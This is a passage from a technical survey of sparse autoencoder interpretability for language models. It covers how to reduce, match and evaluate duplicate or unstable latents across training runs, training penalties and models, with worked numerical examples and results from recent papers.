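These tests measure different things, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. Birardi and Paulo's swap test could compare the methods, because it works with any grouping that has labels for the city, state and capital.

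### One grouping per graph or one for the whole dictionary

Grouping latents for a single prompt is easier than merging them across a whole dictionary. The full Dallas graph has about 698,000 pairs of latents, compared with 2.1 billion in a dictionary of 65,536 latents. A mistaken group also affects only one explanation, and researchers can test a group by changing its activations and observing one known output.

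The prompt also helps with ambiguity, because a latent that responds to several unrelated things may have only one relevant meaning on the Dallas prompt. Birardi and Paulo argue that such a latent can be specific enough for one family of prompts even if it is ambiguous across the dictionary. A global merge has to account for all of the latent's meanings, much as someone grouping relation phrases globally has to decide where to put "belongs to".

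However, supernodes from different graphs are hard to compare. A researcher who wants to know how often a model uses the concept "Portugal" has to decide which supernodes count, and their names may differ. Patel and colleagues had this problem when they searched for the intermediate place by matching text. The search missed matches such as "Portuguese" for "Portugal" and produced false ones such as "University" for "University of Budapest", so they had to correct the results by hand.

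Combining the groups from several graphs can also erase the distinctions that made them useful. Suppose the Dallas graph groups Oklahoma with Louisiana, and the Tulsa graph groups Texas with Louisiana. Taking connected components would then put all three states in one group, even though neither graph grouped Texas with Oklahoma.

ADAG partly avoids this by forming one set of groups for a whole collection of prompts, which makes those graphs comparable with one another but not with graphs from other collections. Cao and colleagues instead form supernodes separately for each prompt, then score each pair of latents by how often they are grouped together. They count the graphs in which the two latents share a supernode, and divide this count by the number of graphs containing the first latent plus the number containing the second, minus the shared count. If one latent appears in 20 graphs, another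 in 15, and they share a supernode in ten, the score is 10/(20 + 15 − 10), or 0.4. On prompts that continue a numbered sequence, clustering these scores produced one group of latents that detect an opening bracket and another that continue repeated patterns.

Two latents can score low either because they belong in different supernodes or because they seldom appear in the same graph. In the example, the score would be 0.4 if the two latents appeared together in ten graphs and always shared a supernode. It would also be 0.4 if they appeared together in 15 graphs and shared a supernode in ten of them. Dividing by the number of graphs that contain both latents would give 1 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

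## Can training be changed so that fewer duplicates arise?

Grouping and merging latents deals with duplicates after training. Researchers can instead prevent many duplicates by changing the training loss so that it is higher when an SAE repeats a concept than when it represents the concept once. A penalty that is too strong would also keep out distinct concepts that are similar, just as a strict check for duplicate customers would reject a son who shares his father's name and address. Changing the loss also requires training a new SAE, whose latents all need new labels.

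### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activations by themselves. The first 6,144 must do the same, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

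L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (A small extra term keeps latents from going dead.)

Nesting mainly targets absorption and splitting where the general latent disappears. In the earlier absorption example, 25% of tokens start with "s" and 5% are the word "short". Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "short" latent absorbs the general feature, the smallest dictionary outputs nothing for "short", and its squared error there rises from 1 to 2. This adds 0.05 to the average loss, while absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by only about 0.003.

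Bussmann and colleagues compared their nested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with Batch Top-K SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. With an average of 40 latents active per token, nesting cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and the number of latents needed to recognize a first letter from three to one. But the share of variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

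Nesting does not directly discourage two copies of a latent at the same level. More than half of the latents belong only to the full dictionary, so the nested loss does not separate them from one another. Latents in the small inner dictionaries can also hedge, which means they tilt towards concepts that often accompany their own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to nesting in *OrtSAE*.

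In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to reduce the remaining redundancy by keeping only the most useful latents and training again. After each run, they estimated how much each latent in the smallest dictionary affected the language model's next-token loss. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total effect, froze those latents' encoder directions, and restarted everything else from random values. They ran seven rounds and selected 197 latents in both of the last two.

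SAEs built around these 197 latents matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including absorption, but their labels became much less accurate when few latents were active. When Martin-Linares and Ling used 197 random directions instead, the SAEs almost stopped using them during training, so the selected directions were useful. They may still include duplicates, because the selection rule never compares latents with one another and could keep two copies that both matter to the output.

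### Penalizing similar directions

Korznikov and colleagues penalize similarity between decoder directions. At each training step they divide the latents at random into blocks of 8,192 and find each latent's highest cosine with any other latent in its block. The loss becomes

L = usual SAE loss + γ × average of (highest cosine)²

with γ = 0.25. In the earlier example of "capital L" and "lowercase l", the split dictionary had a loss of 0.14, and a dictionary with a separate "starts with L" latent had 0.20. The two split latents have a cosine of 0.5, so the new term adds 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, and the split dictionary loses its advantage. (Real losses average over many tokens and latents, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.)

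On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the penalty lowered absorption from 0.220 to 0.095 compared with a Batch Top-K SAE, while the variance explained fell only from 84.3% to 83.6%. To measure composition, Korznikov and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions. The share of their variance it could explain fell from 49% to 34% with the penalty. One Batch Top-K latent for the word "Queen" was nearly equal to a sum of two latents from the new SAE, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles.

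### Penalizing concepts spread over several latents

The method that Jin and colleagues call cross-sample consistency regularization, or C2R, also takes account of how strongly latents fire across a batch of tokens. It adds the following term to the usual loss, multiplied by a constant that they set to 5:

L_C2R = (1/m) Σᵢ ρᵢ² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Latent j is the nearest neighbour of latent i by decoder direction, and ρᵢ is the cosine between their decoder directions, or 0 if the cosine is negative. ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch.

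Suppose a concept occurs on 100 tokens, always at strength 1. A single latent that covers them all has ‖z‖ = √100 = 10. If two latents cover 50 tokens each, their norms sum to √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1, while the ordinary sparsity penalty is 100 in both cases. The new term therefore favours putting the concept in one latent. But if two exact copies both fire at 0.5 on all 100 tokens, their norms sum to 5 + 5 = 10, the same as for one latent. Only the factor ρᵢ² works against such copies. The formula also does not measure whether two latents fire together, although the paper's abstract calls it a penalty on co-activation.

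The cosine factor is also essential for handling absorption. In a batch of 100 tokens with the frequencies of the "short" example, ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖ is 7.24 without absorption and 7.63 with full absorption, but it is lowest, at 7.07, when the "short" latent absorbs a third of the general feature. Multiplying the sum by the squared cosine corrects this, because the cosine, and therefore the product, is 0 when there is no absorption. Jin and colleagues derive a condition under which more absorption always raises the sum, and report that 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked met it.

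Each type of SAE was trained five times on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active per token. The output score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the language model's predictions unchanged. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Output score | Mean highest cosine | Absorption | Latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Top-K | 0.962 | 0.33 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 |
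| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.19 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 0.962 | 0.10 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 |
| C2R | 0.963 | 0.10 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 |

C2R clearly reduced absorption compared with the Batch Top-K SAE without lowering the output score, but the nested dictionaries had the least absorption. The intervals for C2R and the orthogonality penalty overlap. The evidence on splitting is weak, because even the ordinary SAE's interval overlaps with C2R's. Jin and colleagues measure composition by the mean highest cosine, but both penalties lower it directly, so it isn't independent evidence that they work.

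Results on larger models varied. On Llama 3 8B, C2R lowered absorption from 0.147 to 0.041. On Qwen3 8B, absorption was below 0.01 even without it, and all four methods needed the same number of latents per letter.

One downstream test switches off latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it predicts a profession. The Matryoshka SAE scored highest at 0.117, followed by C2R at 0.105, the orthogonality penalty at 0.086 and the Batch Top-K SAE at 0.035. Dead latents made up 0.06% of the dictionary in the Batch Top-K SAE, 0.90% with C2R and 4.61% with the orthogonality penalty. Doubling the strength of C2R reduced absorption further but lowered the output score to 0.952.

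### Training against a second SAE

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a small second SAE on the decoder directions of the first while the first is still learning. Leask and colleagues had used such an SAE only to analyse a finished dictionary. In joint training, the first SAE pays a penalty for every direction that the second can easily reconstruct:

L = usual SAE loss + λ₂ × (1/m) Σᵢ exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

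The vector d̂ᵢ is the second SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction dᵢ. With σ² = 1, a latent's penalty is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0.37 if the squared error is 1. Training alternates between ten steps for the first SAE and five for the second.

In Levinson's main experiment, the second SAE had 1,800 latents for 20,480 directions, so it had to learn components that many directions share. The penalty therefore targets directions that combine such components, like "blue square", which is easy to rebuild from "blue" and "square". A direction repeated in fifty latents would probably be easy to rebuild too, but a single pair of duplicates might escape the penalty.

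On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of two latents by 7.5%, compared with an SAE trained alone. The average score in an automated test of labels rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Using this SAE's reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone. At the highest penalty, correlations increased. Levinson did not measure absorption or splitting. On Gemma 2 9B, label scores rose by 8.6%, but those SAEs had not finished converging.

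Levinson's examples show that an inventory can grow when fewer latents mix several meanings. One latent for "let" became three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. A latent for "cookies" became one for food and two for web browsers. This separates the two senses, but the two browser latents look like duplicates.

### Features that really are similar

The main objection to penalties on similar directions is that related features may have similar directions in the language model itself. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using features they knew in advance. They trained a network to compress and then reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The network gave similar directions to words that often occur together, because the overlap helped reconstruction. For example, the presence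 of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

This clustering was strong when the network had to compress the lists into 200 numbers and weaker with 800. It returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language-model training. Keeping features apart requires a total squared weight roughly equal to the number of features, while letting them overlap requires a total of only about the number of dimensions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar overlap in real language models, for a small set of features that people had rated.

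A penalty can hide such overlap without harming reconstruction. Suppose the model's directions for "July" and "summer" have a cosine of 0.5. A dictionary could keep the direction for "summer" and reduce "July" to the part at right angles to it. Reconstructing "July" then requires the "July" latent to fire at 0.87 and the "summer" latent at 0.5, even in a text about July in Australia. The reconstruction is perfect and the cosine between the two latents' directions is 0, but the "summer" latent fires where it shouldn't. The good output scores of C2R and the orthogonality penalty therefore don't rule out this problem.

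C2R could also merge distinct features, because it favours concentrating the activations of similar latents in one of them. Zhang and Wang's latent for "they" and their latent for "he" and "she" never fired together but had a cosine of 0.76. C2R weights pairs by their squared cosine, so it would give this pair a weight of 0.58. Jin and colleagues argue that the method is selective enough to avoid merging distinct features. They say redundant latents usually have similar directions, while distinct features are nearly orthogonal in such a high-dimensional space. C2R therefore considers only each latent's nearest neighbour, and its weight falls from 0.81 at a cosine of 0.9 to 0.01 at 0.1.

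Their experiments support a selective penalty. Removing the cosine weighting damaged reconstruction even more than penalizing all pairs did, lowering the output score to 0.844. These results show that C2R does less harm than cruder versions, but they don't test the assumption that distinct features are nearly at right angles, which Prieto and colleagues' results call into question. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

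The best defence of these penalties is that a dictionary can represent similarity with a shared latent. If "January" and "July" both activate a "month" latent, the latents for what distinguishes them can be at right angles. The "Queen" example fits this pattern. The defence is weaker for the ring of months, because a plane has room for at most four directions with no positive cosine between any two. Twelve month latents would have to point partly out of the plane or be replaced by fewer latents.

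Korznikov and colleagues found that 9% of the latents in their SAE had a cosine below 0.2 with every latent in a Batch Top-K SAE, while 1.5% of the Batch Top-K latents had no closer match in theirs. They count the 9% as newly discovered features, but latents that the penalty had pushed away from true features could look the same. The average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in their SAEs was also close to that of random directions, which would be surprising if the dictionary had preserved much of the overlap between related features.

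Another option is to change the language model to suit the dictionary. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, trained an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with an orthogonality penalty and then fine-tuned the model with the SAE in place. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall, and they could swap one name for another more cleanly, as when "Mike" became "Aquaman" and the answer stayed correct. Features did not become orthogonal without a penalty. The experiment shows that a model can work with nearly orthogonal features on this task, but not that the original model used them.

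Some designs encourage orthogonality only where it is easier to justify. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies an orthogonality penalty only to the most general latents, to avoid having several latents for "dog". *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. This favours right angles between general and specific features but allows related features at the same level to overlap.

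The published comparisons do not show whether the penalties preserve related features, because they rely mainly on first-letter tests and on the cosines that the penalties reduce. A more direct test would be to train SAEs on Prieto and colleagues' word data with and without each penalty, and check whether "December" and "Christmas" keep separate latents that fire on the right passages. Until that is done, it is safer to keep an ordinary SAE alongside a penalized one, because a penalized dictionary does not show which latents it would have learned without the penalty.

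## Do independently trained dictionaries contain the same features?

Two SAE training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that determines the random initial weights, produce different dictionaries. A latent that appears in both dictionaries probably represents a real feature of the model. A latent that appears in only one could represent a real feature that the other run missed, or it could be an artifact of training.

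### Matching two dictionaries

One-to-one assignment gives each latent its own partner in the other dictionary and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several latents then share a partner. Suppose dictionaries A and B have two latents each, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

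| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| A2 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves B2 unmatched. Assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that pairing totals 1.74 and the other totals only 1.11. A1 is therefore not matched with B1, its closest counterpart.

The two methods usually agree on real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that the sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%. Assignment is slower, and took a few hours for 65,536 latents in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). When the dictionaries are the same size, both methods pair every latent with another, however dissimilar, so researchers still need a threshold to decide which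 pairs count as matches.

Optimal transport can split a latent's match among several latents in the other dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's energy, or average squared activation. They then move all the mass from one dictionary to the other in the way that minimizes a weighted total, where mass moved between latents with less similar activations gets a higher weight. An extra term spreads the mass out slightly. If a parent latent has split into two children with 60% and 40% of its energy, 60% of its mass goes to the first and 40% to the second. One-to-one assignment would keep only one of these links.

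In one example, two latents from separate 64-latent SAEs for a tiny model of children's stories both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's mass went to its counterpart, but this made up only 54.76% of the counterpart's mass, and the rest came from other latents.

The two percentages differ mostly because the counterpart had 1.8 times as much energy (98.75/54.76), so the smaller latent could have covered at most about 55% of it. The counterpart may be the more general latent, as in the one-way rule from "is mayor of" to "works in". But a counterpart that fired on exactly the same tokens, 1.34 times as strongly, could give the same percentages. Activation similarity would distinguish these two cases, because it is 1 when latents differ only in strength.

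### Why the published figures differ

The best-known result is from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), which found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Other studies report much higher agreement, but they measure different things.

| Study | Language model | Latents | What counts as agreement | Result |
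|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and by decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | The same | 42% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine after one-to-one assignment | About 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Any latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% of latents on average |

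The 0.80 is an average cosine, not a share of latents. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, and all latents would then pass a threshold of 0.7, but it would also be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, and only 70% would then pass. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting three scores for the same SAEs: the average highest cosine, the share of latents above 0.7, and the share that also meets Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

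Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as a dictionary gets wider or activates more latents per token, and rises with longer training. The effect of width varied by model. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for one layer of Pythia-160M, 6% of latents almost never reappeared when the dictionary had 16,384 latents, compared with 47% when it had 65,536. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the effect was much smaller and did not always go in the same direction.

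Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave each design its highest agreement, so their 0.80 is achievable with careful tuning rather than typical of SAEs. Their figure and the one from Gerasimov and colleagues come from the residual stream, whereas Paulo and Belrose's main figures come from the output of a single component in one layer. No study has varied these factors one at a time to explain the whole gap between 30% and 75%.

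The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most reproducible. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement in Top-K and Batch Top-K SAEs, while the other two teams found more agreement in ordinary SAEs with a sparsity penalty. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs at similar sparsity, 81% of an ordinary SAE's latents reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for Top-K. However, the ordinary SAE explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for Top-K). Song and colleagues' ordinary SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly, which may explain part of the disagreement.

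Rare latents generally recur less. In Song and colleagues' Top-K SAEs, the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured activations. In their larger dictionaries, the weakest latents, which together supplied 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost. The strongest latents, which supplied half of the energy, accounted for only 16–29%. Auditors looking for rare behaviour therefore depend on the latents least likely to recur in another training run.

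Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection, started from the same seed. The shared seed can inflate agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent runs.

### Latents that recur and latents that do not

Two runs can show only whether a latent recurred once. To estimate how often each latent recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-K SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, presented in the same order. They took one SAE as a reference and calculated, for each of its latents,

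reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it) / 95

A latent counted as stable if its rate was at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the other SAEs) and unstable if its rate was at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount.

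They then switched off some latents of each kind and measured the effect on the SAE's reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage.

Stable and unstable latents also have different labels. Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones more often respond to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. But a latent that does not recur can still have a clear meaning. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme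 Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words.

Some of these features may fail to recur because SAEs from different runs divide the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which one run's unstable latents vary. Those directions could reproduce another run's unstable latents almost as well as those of the original run, which suggests that the two sets covered much the same subspace even though the individual latents differed.

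Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data, made by combining 100 known features in 32 dimensions, eight at a time. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane, so each run can learn a different set without losing much accuracy. The ring of months has the same problem, because two runs could place their latents at different points around it.

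This suggests recording the shared subspace as one entry in an inventory and listing each run's latents under it. But the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example. The unstable latents in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones, and sharing so large a subspace shows much less agreement between two runs than sharing a plane.

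### One dictionary from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also combined latents from several runs into a new SAE, in four steps:

1. Go through the latents of all the source SAEs in order, and add each one to a pool only if its cosine with every latent already there is below 0.7.
2. Estimate how often each pooled latent reappears among the source SAEs.
3. Build a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest rates.
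4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. Each source SAE had 1 billion.

The new SAE contained far fewer unstable latents and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its latents were slightly easier to label, with an average score of 0.850 compared with 0.818. It did slightly worse on two tests that switch off latents to change a classifier's behaviour, scoring 0.258 against 0.269 on one and 0.090 against 0.107 on the other. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents reconstructed activations worse than one trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens.

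The first step is greedy deduplication, so its result depends on the order of the latents. It would also discard one of Zhang and Wang's two pronoun latents as a duplicate. Selecting by reappearance rate removes rare features as well as latents that arose by chance in training. During the final step, some latents drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions help reconstruction.

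Another approach is to make the runs agree more. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that runs diverge partly because a simple encoder calculates activations inaccurately and the decoder learns from those errors. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a search for the best activations for each input. Across two vision models and two language models, it raised the average cosine similarity between matched latents to 0.84, about 18% above the average for six kinds of SAE. The search slows training, and they tested ConSDL only on small models.

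Experiments with ConSDL also show that duplicates can inflate agreement. If both dictionaries contain fifty copies of one concept, one-to-one assignment counts fifty good matches. One version of ConSDL for a vision model had an average matched cosine of 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. Adding a penalty on similar latents that fire together cut the number of near-copies to one, and the average cosine fell to 0.78. Researchers should therefore deduplicate each dictionary before measuring agreement between them.

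### How much agreement chance would produce

Even between two random dictionaries, each latent's best match has some similarity to it, because there are thousands of candidates. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, but the highest cosine between one direction and 16,384 random ones is about 0.14. This chance level is higher in smaller models, which have fewer dimensions.

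In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured agreement against this chance level in a small 128-dimensional network trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when the dictionaries still agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also found dictionaries whose reconstruction had apparently converged while their agreement was within 1.5% of chance. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same latents.

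Chance matters most for average scores. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is about 19 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions, so random matching cannot explain the 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports the score for two random dictionaries beside its own, so readers can compare its result with chance.

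Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because any SAE trained on real activations adapts to the overall shape of those activations. For a harder baseline, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, and a much smaller share of the latents was stable. Many of these SAEs' latents still received labels that scored well, so one could not have told from the labels that the dictionaries were irreproducible.

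### Whether a match has the same effect

Latents with similar directions may still fire on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) therefore tested matched latents in SAEs for two vision models by removing each latent separately and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of latents. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or paired latents with those of an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed random.

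Most results of this test can be predicted from what the two latents add to the activation vector. Let c be the cosine between their decoder directions, a their activation similarity, and r the overall strength of the match divided by that of the original. The relative squared difference between their contributions is

1 + r² − 2rca

This has a minimum of 1 − (ca)², reached when r equals ca, so it can be 0.25 or less only if ca is at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 therefore fails even if both latents fire on exactly the same tokens. Using this formula with the same limit of 0.25, Li correctly predicted the result of the output test for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting. The usual threshold of 0.7 may be enough to find related latents, but it is too low to assume that one can replace the other.

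### One dictionary for several language models

Different language models have activation vectors of different lengths, so researchers cannot compare their decoder directions directly. They can train a separate SAE for each model and match latents that fire on the same text, but the matches are often poor. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because the models share the same latents, researchers don't have to match them afterward.

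The four models divide text into tokens differently, so the method first finds points where all four have processed exactly the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four models share the same latents. The method scales each model's activations to the same overall size, adds them up and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Each decoder then reconstructs its own model's activation vector from that model's latent activations and also from those of the other three. In half of the training steps, the method selects the latents using only one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

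The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. The correlation between two models' activations of the same latent was 1.8 times as high as between matched latents from separately trained SAEs. Ognev and colleagues also added new models by training only an encoder and decoder for each, which left the existing latents and labels unchanged. For an instruction-tuned Llama and Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company, reconstruction was about as good as with their own SAEs.

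The shared latents may not have the same effect in each model, since scores for their effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Few labels were clear enough to reuse, since only 17% reached the required clarity for even one model. The dictionary also has two latents for "United", so sharing it across models did not remove duplicates within it.

These results show that one dictionary can serve several models, which is weaker than showing that the models have the same features. Training directly rewards agreement between the models, so some of the correlation comes from the training objective. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary with three seeds and found almost identical reconstruction quality, but, as Liu's experiment shows, that does not mean the three runs found the same latents.

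### Whether recurrence shows that a feature is real

Training runs with different seeds usually share their data, loss, width and type of encoder, so any distortion that the loss rewards can appear in all of them. Agreement between these runs is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is real than agreement between runs that use different data and methods.

In absorption, for example, if training reliably produces a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short", this incomplete latent will recur in nearly every run and count as stable. A "blue square" latent in a dictionary with no latents for blue or square will also count as stable if training reliably produces it.

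The random GPT-2 rules out the simplest form of this objection, that SAE training produces the same latents whatever network it is run on. Recurring latents must depend on something the trained model has learned. But every run could still distort what the model learned in the same way.

Results on artificial data give some support for trusting agreement between runs. Choi and colleagues compared several methods on 16 artificial datasets and found a correlation of 0.90 between how well runs agreed and how well they recovered the true directions. The correlation arises partly because harder datasets lower both scores. It also compares whole dictionaries, so it does not show that a particular recurring latent is correct.

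Song and colleagues give a theoretical argument that two Top-K SAEs that perfectly reconstruct suitable data must have identical dictionaries, apart from the order and scale of the latents. The argument assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k directions, and that no two different sums of that kind give the same vector. The data requirement is demanding. Even with only 16 latents and three active at a time, the theorem's data contains 940,800 particular combinations. Top-K SAEs came close to the true directions in such a case with 50,000 examples, so the requirement is not always necessary in practice. But no one can check whether a language model's activations have the structure that the theorem assumes.

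A latent's failure to recur across runs is not good evidence that it is false. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, the learned directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, different runs could represent the same feature with different latents. Other common measures of quality don't reliably show whether a latent is false either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly frozen random weights scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when used to edit the model's behaviour.

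Comparing dictionaries trained with different methods as well as different seeds is a stricter test, because different methods favour different distortions. Training nested dictionaries, for instance, rewards absorption less. If the "starts with S" latent in a nested SAE fires on "short" and its counterpart in an ordinary SAE does not, the mismatch reveals an error that 96 ordinary SAEs might all share.

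## How can a merged inventory be checked without an answer key?

Researchers who match records or relation phrases usually score their groups against a sample sorted by hand. Nobody has a correctly sorted sample of latents, so checking a merged inventory requires other evidence. It also requires deciding which errors matter most, because different standard scores can rank the same two groupings in opposite orders.

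### Counting pairs, items or groups

Pairwise precision is the share of merged pairs that belong together. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the grouping merges. B-cubed scores, which Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin introduced in 1998, average precision and recall over items. An item's precision is the share of its group that belongs with it, counting the item itself, and its recall is the share of its true group that the grouping puts with it.

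Vashishth and colleagues use two further scores. Micro precision is the share of all items that match the most common entity in their group. Macro precision is the share of groups whose items all refer to the same entity. To get recall, they swap the roles of the grouping and the answer key.

Suppose 300 latents represent 102 features. Two of the features have 50 latents each, and the other 100 have two each. One grouping merges the two large groups and gets the rest right. Another gets the large groups right but merges the small ones in pairs, making 50 groups of four. Recall is 1 for both because neither grouping splits a feature.

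| Precision | One wrong merge of two large groups | 50 wrong merges of small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| B-cubed | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Micro | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Macro | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The single large merge creates 2,500 false pairs, almost as many as the 2,550 true pairs in the inventory, so pairwise precision falls to 0.50. Macro precision barely changes, because only one group in 101 is wrong. The 50 small merges create only 200 false pairs but make 50 of the 52 groups wrong. B-cubed and micro precision agree here because the features in each wrong merge have the same number of latents. If a merged group had 90 latents for one feature and 10 for another, its micro precision would be 0.90 and its B-cubed precision 0.82.

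Scores on real data can differ just as much. On the noun phrases of ReVerb45K, Vashishth and colleagues found that grouping phrases by the rare words they share gave a macro F1 of 71.6 out of 100 but a pairwise F1 of 0.5. Standardizing plurals, capitals and similar variations gave a macro F1 of 1.4 and a pairwise F1 of 75.1. Barnes (2015), in *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results*, cites earlier experiments in which such scores often ranked systems differently.

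*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) recommends pairwise scores when each entity has only a few records and suggests cluster-based scores when most entities have many. Latents could fall into either case, so it makes sense to report B-cubed scores for the whole inventory and add pairwise precision, which gives early warning of a few very large false groups.

### Sampling when true matches are rare

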